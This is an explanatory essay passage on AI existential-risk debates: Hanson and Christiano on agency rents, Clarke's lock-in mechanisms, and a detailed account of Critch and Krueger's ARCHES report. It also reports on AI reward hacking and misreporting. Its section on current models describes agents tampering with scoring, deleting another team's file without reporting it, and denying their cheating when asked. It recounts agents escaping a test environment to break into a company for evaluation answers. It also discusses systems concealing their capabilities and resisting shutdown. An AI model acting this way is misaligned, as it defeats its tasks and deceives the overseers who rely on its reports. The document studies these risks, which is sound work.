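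Dai complained more broadly that a vivid story about one danger could make readers forget the others. For example, AIs that merged or copied themselves could form the very large organizations Bostrom had described, even if every system did what its owner wanted. Christiano replied that some of Dai's scenarios would make the failures in his post worse, and that others were separate problems. He said intent alignment might let people build AI that helped with those separate problems, but he was only describing what happens without it. Critch later worked on the problems that intent alignment leaves out. Christiano disagreed with him in 2021, arguing that well-aligned systems would prevent most of the failures Critch described.

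### Do more capable agents serve people worse?

In his reply of 10 April 2019, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson read Christiano's story as an extreme case of the *principal-agent problem*. This problem arises when one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) whose interests differ and whose work is hard to observe. Such an agent can often get more than the minimum needed to hire it, and economists call the excess an *agency rent*. The principal may also get less of what they wanted.

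Hanson thought the natural guess was that if AI does twice as much for us, we gain about twice as much and lose about twice as much to our agents. He understood Christiano to be claiming that the losses would grow so much faster than the gains that people would end up far worse off than before. Hanson knew of no support for this in the large academic literature on agency. Economists have found that agency problems are worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisy, when agents are unique, and when they can coordinate easily. They have not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses are typically modest.

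Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs ministers to run the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would do worse by choosing abler ministers, and suspected the child would do better. He also argued that even if AI turned out to be an unusually difficult agent, it made little sense to work on the problem so long before anyone knew the details.

Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano whether his story needed such enormous rents. He said it did not, and that rents let AI systems accumulate wealth and power of their own while people also become richer. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. Suppose people begin with an economy of 100 units, all under their control, and AI expands it to 1,000 units, of which AI systems control 600. People then have four times as much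 as before but only 40 per cent of the total. Christiano worried about that share, because it determines who shapes the long-run future, and about the possibility that AI systems would use their wealth to fight.

This reply answers Hanson's main objection but weakens the most natural reading of Part I, in which manipulation and fraud leave people worse off. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's interpretation was reasonable given what the essay said. They were also unsure why people should care about their share of influence rather than its total amount, though they suggested that influence over finite resources might be zero-sum.

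The story still requires AI systems to earn and keep some rent. Hanson and Christiano agreed that without rents, the wealth AI generates would go to the AI's owners. Carlier and Davidson thought rents would rise if AI took on complex and opaque tasks, and fall if copies of AI systems competed for the same work. They first wrote that agents would inevitably get some rents, but corrected this to say that AI agents could get some after Dai pointed out that the agent gets none in a standard model where the principal makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A system that its owner switches off after each task may also have no way to save what it earns.

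Carlier and Davidson also questioned how relevant the existing models are to AI. After an extensive search and conversations with several contract theorists, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. The existing models' results are also sensitive to their assumptions, and nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. The economist Daniel Garrett told them that it is easy to write a model in which this is false. If a principal pays an agent to cut carbon dioxide and hasn't thought of a chemical reaction that would do so while killing everyone, the payment may encourage the agent to use that reaction. This conclusion follows so directly from assuming that the principal is unaware of some actions that economists have had little reason to publish it.

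Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce contracts, but Stuart Armstrong argued that human institutions might be unable to enforce them against advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson replied that people would promptly stop using AI if they couldn't hold it to its agreements. But people might tolerate small losses for years if the benefits were large.

Hanson replied that he had never said the literature ruled the story out, only that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents must show it. He added that critics can accuse any theory of making unproven assumptions. He has a point, and the models do undercut the simple argument that greater intelligence leads to greater loss. But a child ruler's able ministers work under laws and alongside rivals who may expose them, and Christiano's story is about what happens when such checks fail. Carlier and Davidson suggested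 studying the history of kings killed by their protectors, which may be a closer comparison than a model of employment.

Researchers have since applied the principal-agent framework to language models. In a 2023 study, Phelps and Ranson found that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) extends the framework to AI agents that delegate to one another, and treats the secret pursuit of other goals as a loss to the principal. Christiano's reply depends on AI systems accumulating rents, and neither paper measures whether they do.

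### Why people might not turn back

The scenario in Part I leads to permanent loss only if people can't reverse it, and Christiano says little about why they couldn't. Sam Clarke addressed this question in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (September 2020), which describes five mechanisms that could keep a society on a bad path.

- **Short-term incentives.** A company or government that gives up AI while its rivals keep using it loses profits, votes or power.
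- **Regulatory capture.** People who profit from the systems lobby against restrictions.
- **Genuine ambiguity.** The available statistics look good because the machines are optimizing them, while critics have only a vague sense that something is wrong.
- **Dependency.** People stop learning the skills they would need to replace the machines, and switching them off could bring society close to collapse.
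- **Opposition.** The AI systems themselves resist changes that would lower their scores.

Clarke tested these mechanisms against history. The first three delayed action on climate change, although the damage is hard to reverse for physical rather than political reasons. Early farmers may have had worse health than hunter-gatherers, but farming communities grew larger and displaced their neighbours. After a few generations, the farmers had too many people and too few of the old skills to return to hunting and gathering.

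His closest parallel was the colonization of New Zealand. In 1769 the Māori were the only people there. British traders offered guns and metal tools, and any tribe that refused risked destruction by neighbours who had accepted. Trade initially made the Māori richer, and around 540 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi knowing that it would bring more settlers. But in 1848 the British bought more than 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money. Once they were established, they broke agreements, confiscated land and waged war. By 1872 they had substantial control over the country's future. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the parallel fit surprisingly well. He regarded dependency and opposition as the main reasons to expect permanent loss.

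The New Zealand case supports Christiano's claim that a group can gain in absolute terms while losing its influence. It also shows how much that loss depends on an opponent, since the British had aims of their own and the power to pursue them, and a crime statistic or a sales target has neither. Clarke acknowledged that bounded services like Drexler's would probably manage only small deceptions, such as giving better protection to people who don't file complaints. The AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy doubted that developers would stop at bounded services, because long-term planning on open-ended problems brings large economic and military returns. Christiano later wrote that he saw misaligned power-seeking as the main way Part I would become permanent. On that view, Part I is not really a separate catastrophe from Part II, because it needs something like Part II's influence-seekers to last.

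Clarke was less certain about how bad the resulting world would be. People might slowly die out, live comfortably without freedom or understanding, or flourish while getting only a small share of what the universe has to offer. He thought Christiano had something like the last of these in mind, but could not see why it was the most likely. Human institutions offer mixed evidence. New York's police tied officers' promotion to crime figures under a system called CompStat. In one year reported crime was down 80 per cent, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 per cent. Pressure to publish also distorts research, but academics still do much valuable work.

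People eventually caught the CompStat manipulation, but Clarke feared that manipulation by a machine would be harder to catch. Shah disagreed in part, arguing that neural networks are easier to inspect than brains, so replacing individual officials with AI might leave an institution about as easy to understand as before. Replacing the whole institution with one system could make it harder to understand. In a footnote, Clarke added that Part I might happen even if researchers solved intent alignment, but he left that possibility for another time.

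### Cheating by current models

In 2019 Christiano had to argue mostly from analogy. Researchers now have direct evidence that individual AI models exploit flawed measures. They call this *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the checks on a task while defeating its purpose.

The broadest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models, and the company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. Faisal (2026) describes the design in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Each model faces 25 scenarios across 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that undermines the task's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one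 scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

Averaged over the scenarios, cheating rates ranged from 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates can also differ widely between models from the same company. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 per cent of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 per cent. Reward hacking is therefore common but not an unavoidable result of current training methods.

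A low score could mean that the model has learned to do what people want, or that it has learned to avoid the kinds of cheating that testers notice. A ranking by cheating rate can't show which is true, which is Christiano's problem with rewarding systems that seem well behaved. The danger could also grow even if the cheating rate stays the same. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute warned that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more harm when they succeed.

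The UK institute AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated without being prompted to, and most would not admit it when asked. AISI counted an action as cheating if the rules prohibited it or it went outside the task's scope. It used another AI model to read the full record of each attempt. Because this monitor could miss cases, AISI treated the results as minimum estimates. At least some of the models recognized the rules. GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then took them, while Claude Mythos Preview made exceptions for itself.

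Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but doesn't eliminate it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 attempts. With ordinary instructions, 37.1 per cent of the apparent successes involved cheating. When the instructions listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, overall cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, but four models cheated more than before. Fewer models searched the web for answers, and more probed the computers that ran the test. This shift is a small example of what Christiano predicted about repairing proxies, that each new rule closes one route and the search finds another. But overall cheating fell by about three-quarters, so the stricter instructions did much more good than harm.

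Some apparent cheating is confusion about the rules. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment that asked OpenAI's Astra model to show its own ability at chess. The model used a chess program in all 20 attempts and never disclosed this. When Hoang gave it a file defining "your own ability" as what it could work out for itself, it used the program in none of five attempts. The result suggests that a vague instruction can make a model look more devious than it is, though five attempts are few and the failure to disclose is still a problem. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants known loopholes in coding tasks so that software can detect when a model uses one, which reduces the need for human judgement.

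These experiments support the mechanism of Part I, at least on a small scale and while people can still check the work. They are weaker evidence for Part II, since a model can cheat on a test without wanting power. The closest link to Part II is a finding by Anthropic researchers in August 2026 that models which had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports. According to the same article, in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, so they wanted access for the sake of a score. Later that year, Vaid (2026) tested whether cheating also spreads from one agent to another in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

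## The ARCHES report of 2020: many people delegating to many AI systems

Clarke's footnote allowed that people might lose control of the future even if every AI system did what its owner wanted. Andrew Critch and David Krueger had taken up that possibility a few months earlier in their 2020 report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and Krueger worked at MILA, an AI institute in Montreal. They described twenty-nine directions for technical AI research, asked how each might help to prevent human extinction, and sorted them by how many people and how many AI systems are involved.

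ARCHES was written for AI researchers who already took the subject seriously, and it does not try to show that extinction is likely. It considers only extinction because that is fairly concrete and nearly everyone agrees it would be bad. This leaves out futures that other writers count as existential catastrophes, including the version of Christiano's story in which people live comfortably but have little say over what happens. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a later history of the field, defines existential safety more broadly, to cover any risk at least comparable to extinction in moral importance. Critch preferred to call dangers other than extinction "societal-scale risks", according to *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blog post about an interview with him. He didn't want the people working on these risks to split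 over which outcomes are worse than extinction.

### AI that nobody could stop

Critch and Krueger introduced a new term for the systems that worried them. An AI system or technology is *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the Earth in a way that meets two conditions:

- The change is at least as significant as everything humanity has done to the Earth so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions.
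- No group of humans could stop or reverse the change, even if they all suddenly agreed to.

People might still be able to steer the change, but that does not count as stopping it.

Critch and Krueger gave three examples of abilities that might be enough. An AI that outperformed all the world's top scientists and engineers together could expand its industry so fast that humans would be as helpless against it as animals are against human industry. A system that copied itself quickly could use up the Earth's resources before anyone intervened. A virus can kill a much larger organism this way without being more intelligent, because it only has to get past the immune system. And a system with enough social skill could persuade nations to hand over their resources; they pointed to how much one man's words had done to bring about the Holocaust.

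None of these examples requires superintelligence, which Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger agreed that a superintelligence could plausibly threaten human survival, but a dangerous system might lack many of the abilities in Bostrom's definition. His argument that a superintelligence would be unstoppable also relies on instrumental convergence, and so seems to assume something like a rational agent with goals. Critch and Krueger wanted a concept that would still apply if the danger came from something other than such an agent. They defined an AI system as any collection of one or more automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate or have the same makers, so an entire economy of competing programs can be a single prepotent system.

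CHAI's announcement, *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)”* (2020), described prepotence as likely to come before superintelligence and called the threat from prepotence "arguably inevitable". The second claim goes further than the report, which leaves the level of risk open.

Critch and Krueger call a prepotent system "misaligned" if it would make the Earth unsurvivable for humans, which can confuse readers who know Christiano's use of the word. Under their definition, a system that kept everyone alive in cages would not be misaligned, but one that killed everyone on a terrorist group's orders would be, even though it would also be intent-aligned with the group.

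The condition about stopping also excludes the kind of failure that critics of the single-AI picture had in mind. Suppose companies keep using a harmful technology because each would lose by giving it up alone, although together they could shut it down. The technology isn't prepotent, because humanity could stop it by agreeing to. Critch and Krueger noticed a related case, in which humanity could prevent its own extinction at every point but never does. They said this case might be very important but did not pursue it.

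### The human fragility argument

The *human fragility argument* is that a prepotent system would be likely to kill people because humans can survive only small changes in their environment. They need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food, air without poisons, and a narrow range of temperature, pressure and radiation. Machines already work where unprotected people would die, such as under the ocean, in space and on Mars. A prepotent system changes the whole Earth, and people can't reverse what it does. The changes may be harmless at first, but many of them would destroy something people need if they continued long enough. Extinction could happen in many ways, even if each one is unlikely.

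A simple calculation, which is not from the report, shows how much depends on that last step. Suppose survival depends on twenty conditions, and a prepotent system has a 5 per cent chance of ruining each one. If the chances are independent:

chance of ruining at least one = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent

If the same precautions protect all twenty conditions, so that they hold or fail together, the chance is still only 5 per cent. A long list of human needs therefore makes extinction likely only if the conditions can fail separately.

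The larger difficulty is that the argument moves from possible systems to the ones people will actually build. Critch and Krueger compared an arbitrarily generated prepotent system to an arbitrarily generated planet, which would probably be uninhabitable. But developers don't choose designs at random, so the dangers of an arbitrary system are very little evidence about the systems they will build. Developers also start with a habitable Earth and have a commercial reason to keep it habitable, since their customers live on it.

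Critch and Krueger recognized this problem. They wrote that the risk depends on the distribution the system comes from, which depends on how much effort people put into safety. They did not estimate how much effort would be enough. For a pessimistic view, they cited *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which Charles Perrow argues that we should expect complex systems with tightly coupled parts to fail catastrophically. For an optimistic view, they cited research on organizations that have run dangerous operations for decades with very few accidents, such as air traffic control and some nuclear power plants. Their formal argument is only that a prepotent system is likely to be unsurvivable if nobody tries to make it safe. This is plausible, but real developers will make some effort.

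The argument is more useful as a warning about side effects. Global warming is largely a side effect of engines and power stations that were working as intended. People can still reduce their emissions, but nobody could stop a prepotent system after discovering a similar mistake, so even a small error could build up indefinitely.

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, has made a similar argument without counting possible Earths. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said that if AIs don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. The host objected that ChatGPT and Claude seem to be trying to help and usually succeed, and Soares replied with an analogy to human evolution. The objection is a good reason not to treat an AI's goals as a random draw. But models that try to help in ordinary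 conversation also cheat on tests, so training does not reliably produce what developers want. Soares's version avoids the problem with random planets, but it requires a claim about what AIs care about, which Critch and Krueger were trying to avoid.

Critch concluded that people should not build prepotent AI. In his interview on a Future of Life Institute podcast, he compared losing control of the Earth to losing control of a set of knobs, which might end up in the wrong positions. ARCHES likewise suggests that people could instead build highly beneficial AI that they can still stop. Yudkowsky and Bostrom had asked how to give the right goals to a system that might be too powerful to correct. Critch thought good goals were not enough, because an AI could look after people and still not let them control it.

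### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger describe people as *delegating* tasks to AI systems, which avoids having to say that the systems have a point of view. There are four types of delegation, with the number of humans always given first:

- **Single/single:** one human stakeholder delegates to one AI system.
- **Single/multi:** one stakeholder delegates to several systems, as when a company runs a fleet of delivery robots.
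- **Multi/single:** several stakeholders delegate to one system, as when a committee oversees an AI that manages an electricity grid.
- **Multi/multi:** several stakeholders delegate to several systems, as when self-driving cars from different makers carry different passengers on the same road.

An institution can be a single stakeholder if it is organized well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. Critch and Krueger leave open when an institution meets this condition. They count AI systems as separate if much more information flows within each system than between them.

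Successful delegation requires three human abilities, which ARCHES illustrates with a chief executive, Alice, and her employee, Bob. Alice needs to understand what Bob can do (*comprehension*), explain what she wants (*instruction*), and be able to cancel his building pass if he starts behaving erratically (*control*).

ARCHES preferred the term "delegation" to "alignment" because it is unclear what alignment means beyond one person and one machine. If ten AI systems serve ten people, they might count as aligned if each serves its owner, or if their combined effect is acceptable to all ten people. In the interview, Critch described a world of many people and many AIs in which some people are quickly getting rich and others quickly getting poor. He thought it important to debate whether those AIs were aligned, but pointed out that one can ask whether AI caused human extinction without settling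 that debate.

He also compared the problem to pollution. People drive to work because they get the whole benefit of the trip, while the harm from the exhaust is spread across everyone. Economists call such a harm to others an *externality*. AI systems could likewise each serve their owners well and together make the world uninhabitable. Critch thought existential risk was more likely to come from externalities like this than from a failure to align individual systems, a forecast the report doesn't make. *The Need for Better Terminology*, a blog post, recounts how its writer had always assumed that solving alignment would prevent an AI catastrophe, and realized on hearing the interview that nothing had justified the assumption.

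### How one system becomes many

One reply is that researchers should start with one person and one machine, because that case is simpler. Critch and Krueger agreed that it comes first, and that the more complicated cases were very unlikely to go well without it. But they thought the complicated cases would follow quickly. According to their *multiplicity thesis*, soon after one stakeholder can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably be incentives for others to share control of it or reproduce it. They described four ways this could happen:

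- Outsiders want to own or control the system because it can have such a large effect.
- The creators disagree about how to use it, perhaps because they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question.
- The creators sell copies.
- Other research groups see what the system can do and build their own.

The thesis is about incentives, which don't always determine what happens. A project with a decisive strategic advantage, in Bostrom's sense, could refuse to sell copies of its system and stop anyone else from building one, so the thesis does not refute the unipolar picture. The close competition among today's developers fits the thesis, but none of them has yet had a system close to prepotence, so nobody knows whether a developer with that much power would share it.

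Critch and Krueger then considered whether people could manage a multi/multi world without preparing technical methods for it. On the optimistic view, they could rely on diplomacy and institutions. For example, scientists discovered in 1973 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) damage the ozone layer, and fourteen years later countries signed the Montreal Protocol to ban their production. The engineers who maintain the internet's basic protocols have also coordinated for decades without a formal hierarchy, relying on "rough consensus and running code".

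For the pessimistic view, ARCHES cited the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted and prices collapsed. It also cited the First World War, when generals had machine guns and mustard gas but had not adapted their tactics to them. It then asked readers to imagine that in ten years half of all humans could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might advance enormously, but pollution and attempts to seize power might also increase enormously.

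None of these cases closely matches advanced AI. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a small group of chemicals, and fourteen years may be far longer than people will have with AI. The flash crash shows that programs can together do something none of their owners wanted. But the market recovered most of its losses the same day, and a prepotent system would by definition allow no such recovery.

Critch and Krueger did not choose between the two views, but they thought pessimism was most useful when it led people to prevent what they feared. They instead offered a value judgement, which they called *multi/multi preparedness*: it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi delegation before the world becomes so unstable that people need the answers. Someone who expects diplomacy to succeed can accept this, but it leaves open how much effort the work deserves compared with single/single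 alignment. Critch gave his own ranking later that year and said which areas he thought researchers were neglecting.

Progress on the single/single case can make the multi/multi case more dangerous. It helps people understand the more complicated cases, but it also makes AI systems ready to sell, and customers may start using them before anyone understands how they will interact. In the interview, Critch said that powerful AI would leave the laboratory on the day it became possible to align it with a single user, because until then nobody could get it to do what they wanted. He compared this with alignment researchers' complaint that AI capabilities were advancing too fast for them. That threshold now looks less sharp, because companies already sell models that cheat on tests. AI can therefore spread through the economy while the single/single problem is only partly solved.

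### Who deploys a deadly system, and why

Critch and Krueger used a series of yes-or-no questions about the developers to classify how people could make the mistake of deploying an unsurvivable AI system. The first "yes" determines the type.

- **1a, uncoordinated development:** Was there no single team mainly responsible for the technology?
- **1b, unrecognized prepotence:** Did the team fail to realize that the system was, or would become, prepotent?
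- **1c, unrecognized misalignment:** Did the team fail to realize that the system was, or would become, misaligned?
- **1d, involuntary deployment:** Was the system deployed without the team's permission?
- **1e, voluntary deployment:** If every answer so far is "no", the team allowed the deployment knowingly.

In the example of type 1a, one group runs an AI system that manages machine-learning development online but lacks one key ability. Around the same time, another group publishes an algorithm, and the system finds it, uses it to gain the missing ability and becomes prepotent. Neither group built the dangerous system alone. Critch and Krueger compared the accumulation of such public ingredients to pollution.

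Type 1b includes systems that conceal what they can do. A system might plan this, but selection could also produce concealment without any intention to deceive, much as in Christiano's account. In a type 1c case, developers know their system is prepotent and hope to do good with it, but overestimate how well they have aligned it.

Type 1d covers accidents, theft, and systems that escape by themselves. It also covers systems that become deadly after deployment without changing, for example because a war has left people less able to cope with the systems' effects. Type 1e covers people who are malicious or don't care whether humanity survives, and developers persuaded by confusing moral arguments, possibly from an AI.

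These questions cover every case because each one deals with the cases the earlier ones leave out. Only type 1a drops the assumption of a single responsible developer. The other four would fit easily into the older literature, and Critch and Krueger noted that Bostrom had already discussed such scenarios extensively.

Their second list, which is more about society, describes four conditions that make these deployments more likely. Unlike the first list, it isn't meant to be complete. Type 2a is an unsafe race between developers, as in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model. Critch and Krueger added that teams in a hurry also neglect security, which makes leaks and theft more likely. Type 2b is the economic displacement of humans. In type 2c, *human enfeeblement*, people who leave their work to machines become weaker and less able to think clearly, and then mismanage dangerous technologies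 inherited from earlier generations. Type 2d is a breakdown in discussion of the risk itself, which might result from false alarms, party politics, secrecy or the subject's association with science fiction.

### An economy that no longer needs people

Type 2b is the scenario in the report furthest from the single-AI picture. It begins with people setting up autonomous companies for ordinary reasons, such as making finance, manufacturing or supply chains more efficient or transparent. These companies outcompete and replace human institutions. Other autonomous companies take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, and supply the rest with raw materials. Eventually some combination of companies can maintain and expand an economy without any human workers or customers.

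People can influence the companies by refusing to trade only until the companies can get everything they need from one another. Critch and Krueger wrote that the machine economy as a whole could then be prepotent. Its waste or use of resources would threaten human life by default, according to the human fragility argument. To prevent this, the leading companies would have to coordinate to provide, or at least allow, something like welfare payments and environmental protection for people who produce nothing the companies need.

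No one would have decided to create this economy. Each founder would have started one company, and none would have been responsible for making the whole economy safe. The outcome therefore counts as uncoordinated development (type 1a). Scott Alexander had imagined a similar economy in 2016, and Critch developed the idea in 2021 as the Production Web.

The weakest step in the argument is the one from losing bargaining power to prepotence. Buying and selling is only one way to influence a company. People could also tax it, take away its licence, vote for a government that would close it, or send soldiers to cut off its electricity. To be prepotent, the machine economy would have to withstand all of these, even if everyone on Earth agreed to use them. Critch and Krueger credit the point to Alan Turing's 1951 lecture on intelligent machinery, but in the passage they quote, Turing says only that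 machines would eventually take control and does not mention trade.

Elsewhere, ARCHES mentions that society may depend on an AI system and that the system may resist being switched off, two obstacles Clarke also described. Dependence alone doesn't make a shutdown impossible, since people unwilling to accept the consequences could still carry one out. The scenario requires either that machines also control the police and armed forces, or that people become so dependent that they couldn't survive a shutdown. Shulman had made a similar point about Christiano's essay.

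Who owns the companies also matters. Bostrom had pointed out that owners of capital could prosper without working, but Critch and Krueger do not say what happens to the shareholders in their scenario. That question became central when Christiano and Critch debated the subject in 2021. As a remedy, Critch and Krueger proposed developing ways of coordinating that would keep both humans and human-aligned AI systems economically relevant.

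### Twenty-nine research directions

Critch and Krueger arranged their research directions by type of delegation and by the human ability each direction would mainly support.

| Delegation | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

According to ARCHES, discoveries about simpler kinds of delegation should help with the more complicated ones, and discoveries about comprehension should help with instruction and control. For most research directions, the report gives an analogy from human life, a scenario in which the research might prevent extinction, existing work to build on, and ways the research could do harm.

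The single/single directions include familiar topics in AI safety, such as explaining a model's decisions, learning people's preferences and making systems accept correction. The list gets shorter as the number of parties grows. Critch and Krueger could only describe problems in controlling several AI systems on behalf of one person. For example, a shutdown procedure that is safe for one system may be dangerous for a hundred at once, just as a hospital can manage if one doctor takes a day off but not if all of them do. Shutting down only some of the systems can be dangerous too. A pilot can normally take off safely, but not if the air traffic controllers have stopped working.

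ARCHES does not commit to a world of many powerful AIs. One research direction it proposes is to classify the relationships that form between AI systems, which may be more complicated than cooperation or competition. If these relationships proved too complicated to make safe, the report says, researchers could argue for building only one very powerful system, or none. AI systems might keep one another in check if the relationships proved manageable.

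Much of the multi-stakeholder research is meant to help rivals share control of AI. Two developers have less reason to race if each has a say in a single system. Each can also block risks that only the other wants to take. Critch and Krueger warned that such arrangements could turn into collusion against the public, and that members of a group can talk each other into a mistake that each would have avoided alone.

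### Sharing one system between people who disagree

Direction 24 is about finding plans that several stakeholders will accept when they disagree about facts or values. If they want different things, one option is to average their wishes. Differences in belief can make a deal easier. In 2017 Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell worked out what a plan must look like to be *subjectively Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other plan looks better to one stakeholder without looking worse to another, when each judges by their own beliefs.

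The basic idea is that the system maximizes a weighted sum of what each stakeholder expects to get, using each stakeholder's own beliefs. If stakeholder *i* starts with weight *w*, then after the system observes some evidence, that stakeholder's wishes count in proportion to:

*w* × the probability that *i* had given to that evidence

Stakeholders who predicted events well therefore gain influence.

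For example, suppose two companies, Alpha and Beta, share an AI system equally and both want to decide what it does next. Before a safety test, Alpha thinks the system has a 90 per cent chance of passing, and Beta thinks it has a 10 per cent chance. If they toss a coin for control, each has a 50 per cent chance of getting it. If they agree that Alpha takes control after a pass and Beta after a failure, each believes it has a 90 per cent chance, so both prefer this plan to the coin toss. The formula gives the same result, since after a pass Alpha's weight is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Beta's is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

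This could persuade two overconfident rivals to join forces when neither would accept an equal split. But the plan is optimal only according to the beliefs they hold at the start. Once the test is over, the loser has a strong incentive to leave and build its own system, so the companies also need a way to enforce the agreement. Bostrom had raised the same difficulty about treaties between AI powers. The companies might also misstate their beliefs to get better terms. Critch and Krueger suggested borrowing from auctions in which bidders have no reason to regret an honest bid. They also worried that people would stop trying to settle factual disagreements if an AI could always find a plan that worked around them.

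### Can a human being stay in the game?

Direction 29, the last in the report, directly addresses the threat of displacement in type 2b. Its goal is economic and social roles in which nobody has much incentive to replace a human with an AI system. The report illustrates the problem with Alice, who writes a blog to attract customers to her small business. Her competitors hire specialists in search ranking. To keep up, she lets a specialist firm choose the layout, then the headlines, and eventually write every post. Her position as the writer was unstable, even though nobody set out to remove her.

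Critch and Krueger proposed studying such cases with *program equilibrium*, a concept that the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In an ordinary game, players are in a *Nash equilibrium* if none of them can do better by changing strategy alone. In a program equilibrium, each player submits a computer program that can read the other player's program, and neither can do better by submitting a different one. Researchers can therefore study the effects of replacing a whole decision-maker as well as changing a single decision.

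A human has no source code to submit, so the definition of a *human-compatible equilibrium* has three parts:

- *H*, a human being
- *P*, a program that models how *H* makes decisions
- *Q*, an AI system

*P* and *Q* must be in a program equilibrium, and *P*'s play against *Q* must predict very well how *H* would play against *Q*. The human's relationship with the AI system should then be stable, to the extent that *P* is a good model of the human.

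Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes cooperate when ordinary players wouldn't. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, each player chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting scores more whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players both defect and get 1 point each.

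Now suppose each player submits a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If the programs predicted each other by simulation, each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and they would never finish. They can avoid this with Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic. It states that if a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of X, then X is true", it can also prove X.

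Let X be the statement that both programs cooperate. If X has a proof, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and X is true. The proof system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove X. Both programs find the proof and get 3 points. Neither player can gain by submitting a program that defects, because the other program would find no proof of cooperation and would defect too. Real programs can't search for proofs forever, and in 2019 Critch published a generalization of the theorem that deals with this limit.

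As a next step, Critch and Krueger suggested building programs of this kind that can cooperate with models of humans taken from cognitive science. They worried that machines might trade mostly with one another because they could prove they were trustworthy, while people could not. The same research could backfire by producing AI systems that cooperate stably with one another but badly with people.

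Critch and Krueger gave three reasons for replacing a human with software. People are harder to inspect, and they may also be slower and make worse decisions. The method addresses only the first reason. Speed and decision quality don't matter in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player only has to choose between two moves, but they matter a great deal in most businesses. A customer who trusts a human and a machine equally still has reason to choose the one that works faster and better. Critch and Krueger mentioned one trivial game in which a human is safe from replacement, where the other party asks "Are you human?" and rewards only those who are, and they wondered whether there were others. A law that reserved certain jobs for people would create such a game, but it would give an advantage to any country or company that ignored it.

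## Which research was neglected: Critch's ranking and cooperative AI, 2019 to 2020

ARCHES did not rank its research directions, but in November 2020 Critch published a ranking of existing fields. He argued that people trying to prevent extinction focused too much on aligning a single AI system with a single user. Earlier research agendas contain little about multiple systems or owners, though some of the researchers had seen the problem and set it aside.

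### Five earlier agendas

ARCHES ends with a review of five technical agendas from 2014 to 2018. Critch and Krueger found that four of them did not directly address AI systems with several stakeholders.

Two of the four came from researchers who shared Yudkowsky's concerns. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (2014), Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues its goals, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent help its programmers correct their mistakes. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Jessica Taylor and colleagues looked for design principles that would keep a learning system aligned with its operators' interests. Neither agenda deals directly with operators who disagree. The exception among the five is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by Stuart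 Russell and colleagues, which has a section on law and ethics that Critch and Krueger were willing to count as work on several stakeholders.

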